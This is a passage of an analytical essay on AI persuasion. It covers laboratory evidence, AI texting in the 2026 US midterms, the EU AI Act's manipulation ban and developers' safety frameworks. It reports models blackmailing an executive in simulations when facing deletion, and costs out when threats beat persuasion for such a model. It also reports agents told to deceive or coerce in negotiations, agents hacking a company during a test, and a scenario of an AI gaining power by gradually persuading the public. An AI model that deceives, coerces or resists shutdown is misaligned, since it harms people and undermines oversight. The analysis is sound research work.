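Caplan's objection is a good one against the idea that AI could make anyone do anything. In Moti Gorin's example, Jacques kills himself after hearing an argument, but only because he already thought that life without God was not worth living. A persuader can look for people whose existing beliefs make them vulnerable, but most people are not like Jacques. But the objection doesn't count against more modest claims. An AI system could sell more cars than any salesman and still fail to talk Caplan into suicide. It would also usually be able to use more than ten words.

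The models lost their lead over the experts when they had to write as slowly and briefly as people, which suggests another limit. In the first experiment, a typical conversation contained six AI replies, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 1,760 words in total. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading them would take more than seven of the conversation's 14 minutes. A model can't give people much more text in the same time, so further gains would have to come from better arguments, longer conversations, or other media such as voice and video.

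Larger models also bring diminishing returns. In the British experiments, each tenfold increase in computing power for initial training added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. On that trend alone, doubling an effect of 13 points would take more than a hundred million times as much computing power. But developers have other ways to improve a model, such as post-training.

Human persuaders often have something to offer besides words. An employer can promote someone, and people want their friends to think well of them. A chatbot normally has no money of its own, and few people gain status by pleasing it, though some chatbots can offer companionship or a shop discount. Having less to offer limits an AI system's influence more than its persuasiveness, because paying people to do something is bribery rather than persuasion.

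Evolution may also have made persuasion unusually hard for AI to master. One reader of the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that people's success in having children has long depended partly on persuading others, but never much on mathematics. We might therefore expect AI to overtake people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, the opposite of what Altman's forecast suggests. The reader admits that the success of language models on r/ChangeMyView counts against this.

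The essay mainly argues that a system only slightly more persuasive than people could still become very powerful. Lenin and Bonaparte gained enormous power with human abilities, and an AI system could support many ambitious people at once, then concentrate on whoever made progress. But such leaders also had soldiers, organisations and a crisis to exploit, and most people with similar ambitions fail, which weakens the comparison. The essay also cites people who have wrecked their lives under a chatbot's influence, though it acknowledges that they are probably more mentally ill than average.

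### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Commentators draw very different conclusions from the contest with experts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive and concludes that AI is already "better than humans at text-based persuasion". In October 2026 Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, placed current systems between the median person and the median professional.

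Linch uses a scale with four levels: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person), and superhuman persuasion. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies, so a model could beat debaters in a chat window and still get a low rating overall. Clark's claim is only about text, which explains part of the disagreement.

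The rest of the difference comes from how they weigh the evidence. Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world than to the experiments. But a system may have little effect because few people have learned to use it well. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes the political consultant Katie Harbath, whose impression is that campaigns are "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. Successful persuasion can also go unnoticed, so not seeing it is weaker evidence than not seeing self-driving cars would be.

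Simon accepts that the models are persuasive but calls this the "easy" part, because getting people's attention is harder. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that voters already receive more messages during an election than they can take in, so AI-generated content adds little, though it may matter more where few other messages circulate. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* adds that people are sceptical of political messages and find reasons to discount information from sources they dislike.

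People may also learn to distrust AI persuaders. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a general warning partly protected people who then talked to a model that tried to change their views. Warnings did not help people who used biased writing assistants, perhaps because people find it easier to stay on guard against an opponent than against a suggestion that feels like their own idea.

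Because of the attention problem, an AI system could be more persuasive than a person in every conversation and still persuade less overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human canvasser gets ten out of 100 people to talk and moves each by five points, while an AI system gets two out of 100 to talk and moves each by 13. The canvasser's total is 50 points and the AI's is 26. The AI could catch up by contacting about twice as many people, which is easy for software, but if every campaign did the same, people would probably reply less often.

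Linch argues that experiments understate how persuasive AI models can be, because researchers face practical and ethical limits. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from r/ChangeMyView. In the secret Zurich experiment on the forum itself, models that could lie about who they were reached about the 98th percentile.

The comparison can't show that lying caused the difference, because the Zurich researchers also counted deltas instead of asking contractors for ratings, and their software picked the best of 16 drafts. But the general point seems right, because an ethics committee would also forbid researchers to befriend a lonely person for a year and then exploit her trust, which a criminal might use a chatbot to do.

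The laboratory results may therefore understate how persuasive an unscrupulous AI system could be once someone is listening, but they overstate how often people would listen.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The American elections of November 2026 gave some evidence of how many people would talk to an AI persuader. A partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political told CBS News that its AI agents had sent over three million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2% of the texts. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) talked with the AI. Vector says that 10% to 20% of people who reply talk for at least an hour, much longer than in the experiments. These figures come from the firm and the campaign, and they measure engagement rather than votes.

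Even if the laboratory effects had carried over in full, they would have been almost impossible to notice. In the American chatbot experiment, about one person in 25 changed their voting intention, and a third of the effect on opinions remained after a month. At those rates, Parsi's 400 conversations would have changed 16 people's intentions, with perhaps five of the changes lasting a month. Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed about 1,400 people's intentions, with about 470 of the changes lasting that long. The number of changed votes might be smaller, because, as David Rand says in AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

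Tadepalli concludes from the elections and other evidence that AI's persuasiveness in the laboratory does not carry over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, who lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

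This is good evidence that AI did not decide the elections in the Republicans' favour, but it doesn't show much about how persuasive chatbots are. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement made with AI can't answer a voter's objections. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The chatbots could have been as persuasive as in the laboratory and still have changed too few votes for a poll to detect.

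Tadepalli also discusses foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These findings support the argument about attention, but the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI could include only the operations it had caught.

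The best evidence on sales and fundraising still comes from experiments. The tests with sponsored e-books and donations to Save the Children involved real rewards, but the researchers paid people to take part.

### When voters ask for advice

A campaign has to compete for voters' attention, but some voters bring their questions to a chatbot. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it his views and asked which candidates best matched them. He already used it for meal planning and job hunting, so nobody had to get his attention or introduce him to it.

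*دراسة أميركية* ("American study"), an article in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, reports Yale University research on about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least once a week. In October 2026, 36% of them asked a chatbot to help them choose a Senate candidate. When people asked for a recommendation without giving their own views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. After people explained their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

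These results weaken the objection about attention, at least for chatbots that people already consult. They don't show that the chatbots changed anyone's vote, and the researchers had not measured whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased. In a separate survey in October, only 8% of Americans said they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, though that is several times the share of people who replied to the campaigns' texts.

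A chatbot that matches candidates to someone's views may also mostly confirm what the person already thinks. Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted by NPR, worries that people will come away more confident without having learned more. That would influence voters without moving them towards one party. To favour a party, the developer, or someone who had tampered with the model, would have to slant its answers. If the slant were obvious enough to change many votes, people might lose the trust in the chatbot that made it influential.

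### Measuring persuasion outside the laboratory

An experiment during a real campaign could test whether the AI's advantage holds outside the laboratory, but the obvious design could need a very large sample. It would send some voters texts from an AI system, send others texts from a trained human, leave the rest alone, and then survey everyone. If only 1.7% of people reply and the AI moves those who do by four points each, the average shift across the whole group is 0.07 points. Detecting that shift would take about 2.1 million people per group, on the assumptions used earlier for a regulator's survey (a standard deviation of 25 and 80% power).

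It would be better to send everyone the same opening message and randomise only the people who reply. Each of them would then talk to an AI persuader, talk to a human professional, or discuss a neutral topic. Detecting a four-point effect would take about 610 people per group, and detecting a two-point difference between the AI and the professional would take about 2,450 per group. Vector's 35,000 conversations would be more than enough. A separate test could compare how many people reply to an AI system and how many reply to a human.

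If the AI still beat the professionals, Linch's estimate would look too low for this kind of persuasion, and attention would better explain the lack of visible effects. If the AI's lead disappeared, the laboratory conditions had probably created that lead.

Effects on opinion may not predict effects on behaviour, so researchers should also measure what people do. They could count donations people make with their own money, purchases that customers don't return, or voter turnout, which American states record. To find out whether AI can beat the best human persuaders, they would need to recruit salespeople or fundraisers with outstanding records and let them work face to face if they preferred.

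Testing the effects of memory and trust would take longer. Researchers could randomly give people an assistant that remembers them or one that doesn't, let them use it for several months, and then have both assistants argue for the same position. If the assistant with memory were no more persuasive, one of the main reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive would look much weaker.

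## How law and developers' safety rules draw the line

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

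### What the EU bans

The article applies to companies that put an AI system on the market and to organisations that use one. They break it only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It must also be plausible that the technique led to the decision and that the decision led to the harm, or would lead to it.

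Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Text chatbots rarely use them. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission counts techniques that people notice but can't resist as manipulative, so it does not accept the theory that manipulation must be hidden.

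Manipulation can count as "purposeful" even if no human intended it. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated it more highly during training when it used them. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

The technique must also lead people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken", which is close to the removal test. The requirement that the decision be impaired protects honest argument. For example, genuine quotes from rival contractors may change a vote, but they leave the voter better informed. Authorities can show that the system was likely to change the behaviour of an average member of the group it targeted, without proving that anyone's behaviour changed. They therefore don't need the large surveys required to detect a small shift. If a system tailors its manipulation to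 individuals, authorities can consider its effect on a particular person instead.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises normally do not count as significant harm, but self-harm does.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the article should be read narrowly, partly because these are the Act's highest fines.

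### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence that appeals to reason and emotion, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves. Emotional appeals are therefore allowed. A system that reads customers' emotions with their knowledge and to help them is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable, for example in a language course whose students know about and have agreed to them.

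The guidelines also say that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. That is too strict as a definition, because many honest persuaders want something their listeners don't. For example, a candidate can give a voter accurate reasons to support a tax that the voter will have to pay. But influence that doesn't fit the Commission's description of persuasion is illegal only if it meets every condition of the ban. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives ordinary advertising some further protection. It says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

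### A sales pitch, a companion and a medicine

Five invented examples show how much depends on the harm.

| Example | Technique | Informed decision | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided pitch for a laptop | Possibly deceptive | Possibly impaired | No | Outside the ban |
| Companion uses guilt to delay one goodbye | Probably manipulative | Slightly impaired | No | Outside the ban |
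| Companion uses guilt for months, and the user becomes dependent and harms herself | Manipulative | Impaired | Yes | Inside the ban |
| Seller's chatbot falsely says a supplement can replace insulin | Deceptive | Impaired | Yes | Inside the ban |
| General chatbot makes the same claim by mistake | Perhaps not deceptive | Impaired | Yes | Depends on precautions |

In the first example, a shop's chatbot praises a laptop accurately but leaves out an equally good one that costs €200 less. The Commission notes that, under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if the way a seller presents it distorts the buyer's decision. Overpaying by €200 is unlikely to count as significant harm, but consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so the shop could still have broken it.

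The companion is harder to judge. "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people talking for an average of 42 seconds, too little to harm most of them. Under the guidelines, a companion that merely makes itself engaging is lawful, while their example of a dangerous one makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but either could send the same message. Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to prove. The month-long experiment with warm chatbots found signs of attachment but no detectable damage to emotional or social health.

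Article 5(1)(b) of the Act also bans the harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban applies even if the person's ability to make an informed decision is not impaired. It could cover an AI companion that exploited a child, but not one that exploited a lonely adult, because the Commission says anyone can be lonely. Only the general ban on manipulation could protect the adult.

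China's rules for human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address emotional dependence. Rules for a particular kind of product can, in principle, set duties for every companion app without anyone having to prove that a given message was manipulative. The disadvantage is that they also affect apps whose users are content and unharmed.

The medical examples differ only in where the falsehood came from. Both get the same result under the removal test, but the Commission may excuse a mistake if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards. The excuse is weaker if the provider offers the system for sensitive uses such as health.

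### Why threats fit criminal law better

A threat does not fit the article well, because it need not impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The blackmailed executive in the simulations knew exactly what his options were and what would follow from each. The model wronged him by attaching a penalty to one of them.

To prove extortion, a prosecutor generally has to show that someone made a demand and backed it with a threat. The prosecutor doesn't need to define manipulation or measure the victim's beliefs. The European Commission says the AI Act complements criminal law on offences such as fraud and coercion. The Act's main addition is that it can apply to the company that supplied an AI system before anyone has used the system to commit a crime.

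Criminal law is harder to apply when no human decided to make the threat, because extortion normally requires a person with a guilty mind. Some developers now address this case in their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes in "loss of control" any autonomous conduct by a model that would be extortion if a human did it. The document covers persuasion separately, under "harmful manipulation", where its rules are much less definite.

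### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

Developers' safety frameworks mostly address what a model can do, whereas Article 5 addresses what a system does to people. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of them. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria for tracking. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

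The experimental evidence mostly supports that. Researchers can measure persuasion, but the effects found so far are moderate and fade over months, and a second conversation can reverse a false belief. A stolen election would be much harder to undo, though, and might count as severe if the definition covered more than casualties and money. The framework also keeps some related abilities under study, including tricking people as part of a cyberattack and deceiving the humans who oversee a model.

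According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations into misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion.

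The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to provide much of the defence against persuasion but says this does not let OpenAI "off the hook". He is right that developers still have a duty to test their models. But the old top level would have restricted very little so far, because the models in the expert contest were far from able to convince nearly everyone.

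OpenAI has since rewritten some of these rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec of October 2026 has five core values, including honesty and human agency, and says models should help users make their own decisions. A model that followed it would presumably not use guilt to keep someone talking, but OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully follow it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also promises changes to the Preparedness Framework, citing hacking and the control of models during training, but does not mention persuasion.

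### Its return under the EU code

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should assess large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. The OpenAI governance framework, which is partly a summary of how the company meets the code, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference.

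One of OpenAI's risk documents covers persuasion again, but without a threshold. The framework describes three levels of danger each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

There is a good argument for monitoring how models are used. A test of persuasive ability cannot reveal whether someone will use the model to promote vaccines or to spread lies about them, while monitoring may catch a network of fake accounts. But manipulation is difficult to recognise in ordinary conversations, and classifiers raise many false alarms when manipulation is rare. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, both internally and externally. It expanded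 this monitoring after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, but a monitor that detects hacking won't necessarily detect a slanted answer.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. In the latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google would need a documented safety case before releasing such a model widely. The framework also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced groups.

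Google limits these precautions for much the same reason that OpenAI's criteria exclude persuasion. Google argues that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself, so it opposes security measures that would greatly hold back innovation. The companies seem to agree more about the nature of the risk than their frameworks suggest, but they disagree about whether a slow harm should have its own threshold.

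A threshold is useful because crossing it obliges the company to act, but this one is vague. Google does not specify how large a change in belief is "substantial", so nobody outside the company could tell whether the 13-point effect in the expert contest would qualify. Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, so the company can at least compare models. The 2026 framework introduced a lower warning level for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

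Google may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival's model were already as manipulative and had few safeguards, Google could conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. That is reasonable for one release, but if every developer followed the same rule, each could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

### The free-speech objection

AI persuades mostly by methods that people are free to use, such as giving facts, answering objections and appealing to emotion. A ban broad enough to cover every harmful use of these methods would also cover ordinary argument.

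Someone has to decide which claims are misleading, and that power is dangerous in politics. In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Even a fair regulator would therefore have penalised one side more often, and that side would have suspected bias. A government could also use this power to silence its critics.

Companies may also become too cautious. A developer that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover, and gains little from any one political conversation, has a reason to make its model avoid controversial subjects. People might miss a chatbot's best case for abolishing the monarchy, even if few would miss its arguments for a false conspiracy theory. Limiting persuasive ability itself would also make models less able to talk people out of false beliefs.

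The case for a ban is strongest where the speech expresses little opinion, such as a companion app pretending to be hurt when a user says goodnight. Consumer law already forbids misleading sales claims, and this has not ended advertising. The EU article also doesn't cover most argument, because it requires both an impaired decision and significant harm.

Such a narrow ban largely misses political persuasion. If a popular assistant used selective facts to move a million voters by three points, it might change an election without causing any of them physical, psychological or financial harm. The European Commission mentions wider social harms, but mainly as harms that can accompany harm to individuals. Separate EU rules require openness about political advertising and explicit consent for targeting it with personal data, but a chatbot's answers to someone asking how to vote may not count as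 advertising.

Disclosure rules avoid much of the free-speech problem, because nobody has to judge whether an argument is true. The AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine. A company can also disclose who is paying for a recommendation. Disclosure does not make people much harder to persuade, as the experiments with sponsored e-books showed. But it can still be useful when persuasion succeeds, because someone who knows about the sponsor and still wants the book has made a better-informed choice.

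The EU ban has been enforced too little to judge whether it is too broad or too narrow, and no fine under Article 5(1)(a) seems to be public yet. The ban took effect in February 2025, but member states had until that August to name the authorities that enforce it. The Commission's examples are hypothetical. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that older EU laws on personal data and online platforms already strictly regulate some of the same practices. Regulators may therefore handle many cases under those laws, which do not require them to prove significant harm.

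## Which kind works better, and what each could lead to

Whether persuasion or pressure works better depends on what the influencer needs. A threat can make someone hand over a password without changing their mind, but it is a poor way to get a colleague to work hard on a project for a year. Most direct comparisons come from workplace research, which distinguishes people who merely do as they are told from people who want to do the work.

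### What works on people at work

Falbe and Yukl (1992), in *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, analysed people's accounts of times when someone at work had tried to influence them. They sorted the attempts into nine tactics and the outcomes into resistance, compliance and commitment. Compliance and commitment both count as success, but they differ in motivation, as Bongiorno (2008) explains in *How to Combine Influence Tactics*. People who comply do the task without enthusiasm and aren't convinced that it matters, while people who are committed think it is worth doing and tend to keep thinking so.

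The figures below come from Open Education Alberta's *What is Influence?*, a textbook chapter that adapts the study's results. The chapter lists identical figures for exchange and personal appeals, which may be a copying error, so the table leaves out exchange.

| Tactic | Share of incidents | Resistance | Compliance | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeals | 2% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
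| Consultation | 2% | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Personal appeals | 7% | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Ingratiation | 6% | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Rational persuasion | 54% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Pressure | 6% | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Coalitions | 3% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Legitimating | 13% | 44% | 56% | 0% |

The hard tactics (pressure, coalitions and legitimating) produced commitment only about 1% of the time, compared with 28% for the other five. These averages are weighted by how often people used each tactic. But the hard tactics were not much worse at getting people to act. About 51% of their targets did what the influencer wanted, compared with 58% for the soft tactics. Rational persuasion met resistance almost half the time, only nine percentage points less often than pressure.

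The main advantage of soft tactics was that people were more willing. This is partly to be expected, because a boss who threatens someone has not tried to show them that the task is worthwhile. The most striking figure, 90% commitment after inspirational appeals, probably rests on very few cases, because these appeals made up only 2% of the incidents.

The study also can't show that the tactics caused the outcomes. Wisecarver, Schneider and colleagues (2011) write in *Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities for Military Leader Influence* that leaders tend to start with whatever is likely to work for the least effort, and add other tactics if that fails or they expect strong resistance. If bosses save pressure for their most stubborn subordinates, it will fail more often than other tactics even if it is just as effective. The kind of request matters too. Dosier, Case and Keys (1988) found in *How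 Managers Influence Subordinates* that managers were more likely to succeed when starting new tasks than when trying to stop people breaking rules. Threats tended to go with failure in their data, but managers may have made them mostly over broken rules, where they were less likely to succeed anyway.

Later research broadly agrees with Falbe and Yukl. *How do I get my way?* (2017) pooled 49 samples with 8,987 people. Pressure was associated with worse outcomes, and rational persuasion was the only one of 11 tactics positively associated with every kind of outcome in every kind of study.

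Experiments are rarer. Bongiorno had 103 people read an invented email from a fellow manager and say how committed they would be to its request. Strong arguments produced more commitment than weak ones, but adding flattery or mentioning personal benefits made no difference. This conflicts with Falbe and Yukl's finding that combining two soft tactics, or a soft tactic with reasons, worked better than any tactic alone. But the participants knew the email was hypothetical, and flattery from a real colleague might have more effect. The experiment did not test pressure.

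Wisecarver and colleagues point out that compliance without commitment may be enough in some military situations, where speed matters more than enthusiasm. It may also be enough for an AI system that needs someone to do one thing once. But "pressure" in this research includes persistent reminders as well as threats, so the figures are weak evidence of how often blackmail would work.

### AI agents negotiating over a meeting

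Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested persuasion, deception and coercion in the same negotiation. Two AI models, each representing a user, had to agree on a meeting time. One model, the influencer, had a preferred time. It scored 1 for getting that time, 0.5 for another acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no agreement.

The researchers told the influencer to persuade, deceive or coerce the other agent, or, in the comparison runs, to negotiate fairly. They gave it tools to penalize the other agent so that its threats would be credible. They ran each of 18 model pairings 100 times under each instruction.

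| Instruction | Got preferred time | No agreement | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | – | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |

The last column is based on the assumption that every run that ended with neither the preferred time nor a breakdown ended with an acceptable time. Persuasion and coercion won the preferred time far more often than fair negotiation did, but the talks also broke down so often that the average score barely rose. Deception raised the average score by about 0.28. It helped in 15 of the 18 pairings and hurt in none, whereas coercion helped in nine and hurt in seven.

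The breakdowns were partly the influencer's fault. When it used persuasion, talks most often failed because it rejected a compromise offered by the other agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If it had accepted a time worth 0.5 in every failed negotiation, its average score could have been much higher with persuasion (up to 0.68) and coercion (up to 0.77). The maximum for deception would have risen less, to 0.85, but would still have been the highest. The coercion runs also allowed only eight turns instead of 12, so some of those negotiations may have run out of time.

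Lying carried little risk in this test, because one agent presumably could not check the other user's diary, and the two agents did not have to deal with each other again. If a human assistant invents appointments to get her way, people may not believe her the next time.

In the study's other tests, one agent needed a second agent's approval. All three kinds of influence increased approvals on average, and deception increased them most.

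None of the targets in these experiments were human, so, as in the nuclear simulations, their responses to threats are a poor guide to how people would respond. The influencers were also following instructions, so the results measure what models can do when told to, not what they would choose to do. Even when instructed, some models rarely made threats. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 17 of its 2,221 coercion runs, all in the scheduling test, and each time it threatened to give the other agent a bad report.

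### A crowd tries to change one man's mind

In 2025, the writer of Manifold's newsletter ran an informal experiment on influence. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. He opened a market on whether its users could persuade him to settle that same market as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". People could use any method short of violence or other crimes, and a couple of hundred traders took part.

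Some users threatened to give him bad ratings, and he announced that he would not negotiate. Others threatened to eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, donate to a politician or, in one case, cut off their own toes. Bribes of play money failed because he already had plenty, and offers of cat pictures also failed. One user, Tony, wrote to him every day, alternating between aggressive and friendly messages, and eventually met him in person. Tony had made a side bet with his son about the outcome.

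On the last day, several people promised donations to charities the man considered effective. He settled the market as "yes", and people then donated about $4,000, though he thought they might have given roughly half of that anyway. He credited Tony most, and said the bet with the son had been one of the most persuasive elements. He also mentioned guilt, and thought the positive and negative methods had been about equally persuasive.

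He had expected to hold out, and in hindsight put the chance at about 80%. He explained that persuasion is "thermostatic", meaning that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other side pushed back. If some traders could bribe him or threaten him with bad ratings, those who had bet on "no" could do the same.

This describes a public contest with money on both sides reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to all influence. One reader objected that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who tells someone to drink encourages others to join in. Counter-pressure also requires opponents who know what is happening. The traders could read one another's comments, but when a chatbot talks privately with a voter, nobody else is there to argue back.

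We can conclude little else from the case. The man chose the question, set the rules and decided whether he had been convinced. Nothing important depended on his answer, and he admitted that an experiment in which he could never change his mind would have been pointless. Someone guarding a bank's systems would have better reasons to refuse $4,000. Because so many people used so many methods at once, his own account is the only evidence of which ones mattered, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. The experiment also had no AI persuader, so we can't tell from it how an AI system would have done.

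The donations were a kind of bribe, paid to a charity instead of to him, so much of what moved him was not persuasion under the definitions used here. If the donors had withdrawn their promises, he might well have gone back to "no".

### Choosing between persuasion and threats

An AI system, or a person using one, that wanted to influence somebody would have to weigh the likely gain against the risk of exposure. Suppose success is worth *V* and exposure would cost *L*. Persuasion succeeds with probability *a* and leads to exposure with probability *e*, while a threat succeeds with probability *b* and leads to exposure with probability *f*. If the attempts themselves cost nothing, a threat is the better choice only when

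(*b* − *a*)*V* > (*f* − *e*)*L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuasion has a 10% chance of working on a determined opponent and a 2% chance of exposure, while a threat has a 50% chance of working and a 30% chance of exposure. The threat is then better if 0.4*V* is more than 0.28*L*, which means the loss from exposure (*L*) must be less than about 1.4 times the value of success (*V*). A company with customers and a reputation would usually do better to persuade. A model due to be wiped at 5 p.m. has almost nothing to lose, so *L* is close to zero and the threat looks better. That may be one reason why blackmail rates were so high in the simulations, though the models may not have made this calculation.

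Persuasion is easier than blackmail to use on many targets. A chatbot can repeat the same argument to a million people, but a blackmailer needs something damaging on each one. AI may reduce this difference, since software can search stolen files for secrets much faster than a person can. Even so, the risk of exposure grows with each person threatened. If each target has a 5% chance of reporting a threat, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five targets and 92% with 50. People are less likely to report a slanted argument because they are less likely to notice it.

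It is less clear which kind has the more lasting effect. The AI's effect on opinions in the expert contest had largely faded months later. A threat to reveal a secret does not fade in the same way, because the secret can be just as damaging a year later. But the blackmailer has to keep watching the target, and each new demand makes the promise to keep quiet less believable. Dosier and colleagues suggest that failed attempts at influence can also damage the relationship between a manager and a subordinate, which would make later persuasion harder.

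Threats and lies are most useful for getting someone to do something that can't be undone, such as transferring money, because the influencer may not care what the target thinks later. They are less useful for work that requires initiative, because a frightened engineer can do the minimum, make deliberate mistakes or wait for a chance to tell someone.

Threats have their clearest advantage over persuasion when people have already made up their minds, because a threat can work without changing their opinion if it makes refusing worse for them than giving in. The AI in the expert contest, which relied on persuasion, failed to win over more than half of its opponents.

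Lying takes as little effort as arguing honestly, and it can also sway people who would otherwise refuse, as long as their refusal depends on facts. A woman who won't sell her house below a certain price might accept less if she believes a motorway is coming. A lie about a motorway won't work if she refuses to sell because her mother was born there. Deception suits a single deal with someone who can't check the claim better than it suits a long relationship, where one discovered lie can destroy the trust on which all later influence depends.

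### Winning the public over gradually

An AI system might gain power by persuading many people a little at a time, without anyone having to act against their will. Users could come to agree with it, elect politicians who agree with it, and support giving it more authority, until the people who might object are too few to matter. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a similar process working through ambitious individuals.

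How far AI persuasion could move people depends on whether small shifts add up. Suppose an assistant discusses politics with its users once a month, and each conversation moves them by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If each shift fades at a steady rate to 1.9 points after ten months, as in the expert contest, the total just after each conversation would level off at about 74 points, enough to turn most opponents into supporters. If two-thirds of each shift disappears within a month, as in the American election experiment, the total would level off at about 20. If later conversations only restore what people have forgotten, it would never exceed 13. No one has tested which of these is closest to what would happen.

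The least plausible step is that all this happens without organised opposition. A shift of 20 points across a country would be obvious in opinion polls, even if the cause was unclear. Parties losing support would look for the reason, and could use their own AI persuaders. This is the Manifold writer's thermostat on a larger scale. That thermostat would fail if one company's assistant had most of the users and its rivals had no comparable way to reach them, or if the people who could object had come to rely on the same assistant.

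### Entrenched ideologies

The researcher Beth Barnes describes a slower danger in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was still current. Many people want to keep their beliefs from changing and pass them on, and the religions and political movements that encourage this tend to grow. But they transmit their ideas unreliably, which limits their growth. Children leave, converts lose interest, and false claims eventually embarrass those who repeat them. Persuasive AI could remove many of these limits. People would then have more reason to let themselves and their children hear only from systems that share their views, for fear of being manipulated by any other. At the extreme, this could lead to isolated groups that can't cooperate, or an authoritarian government that never falls.

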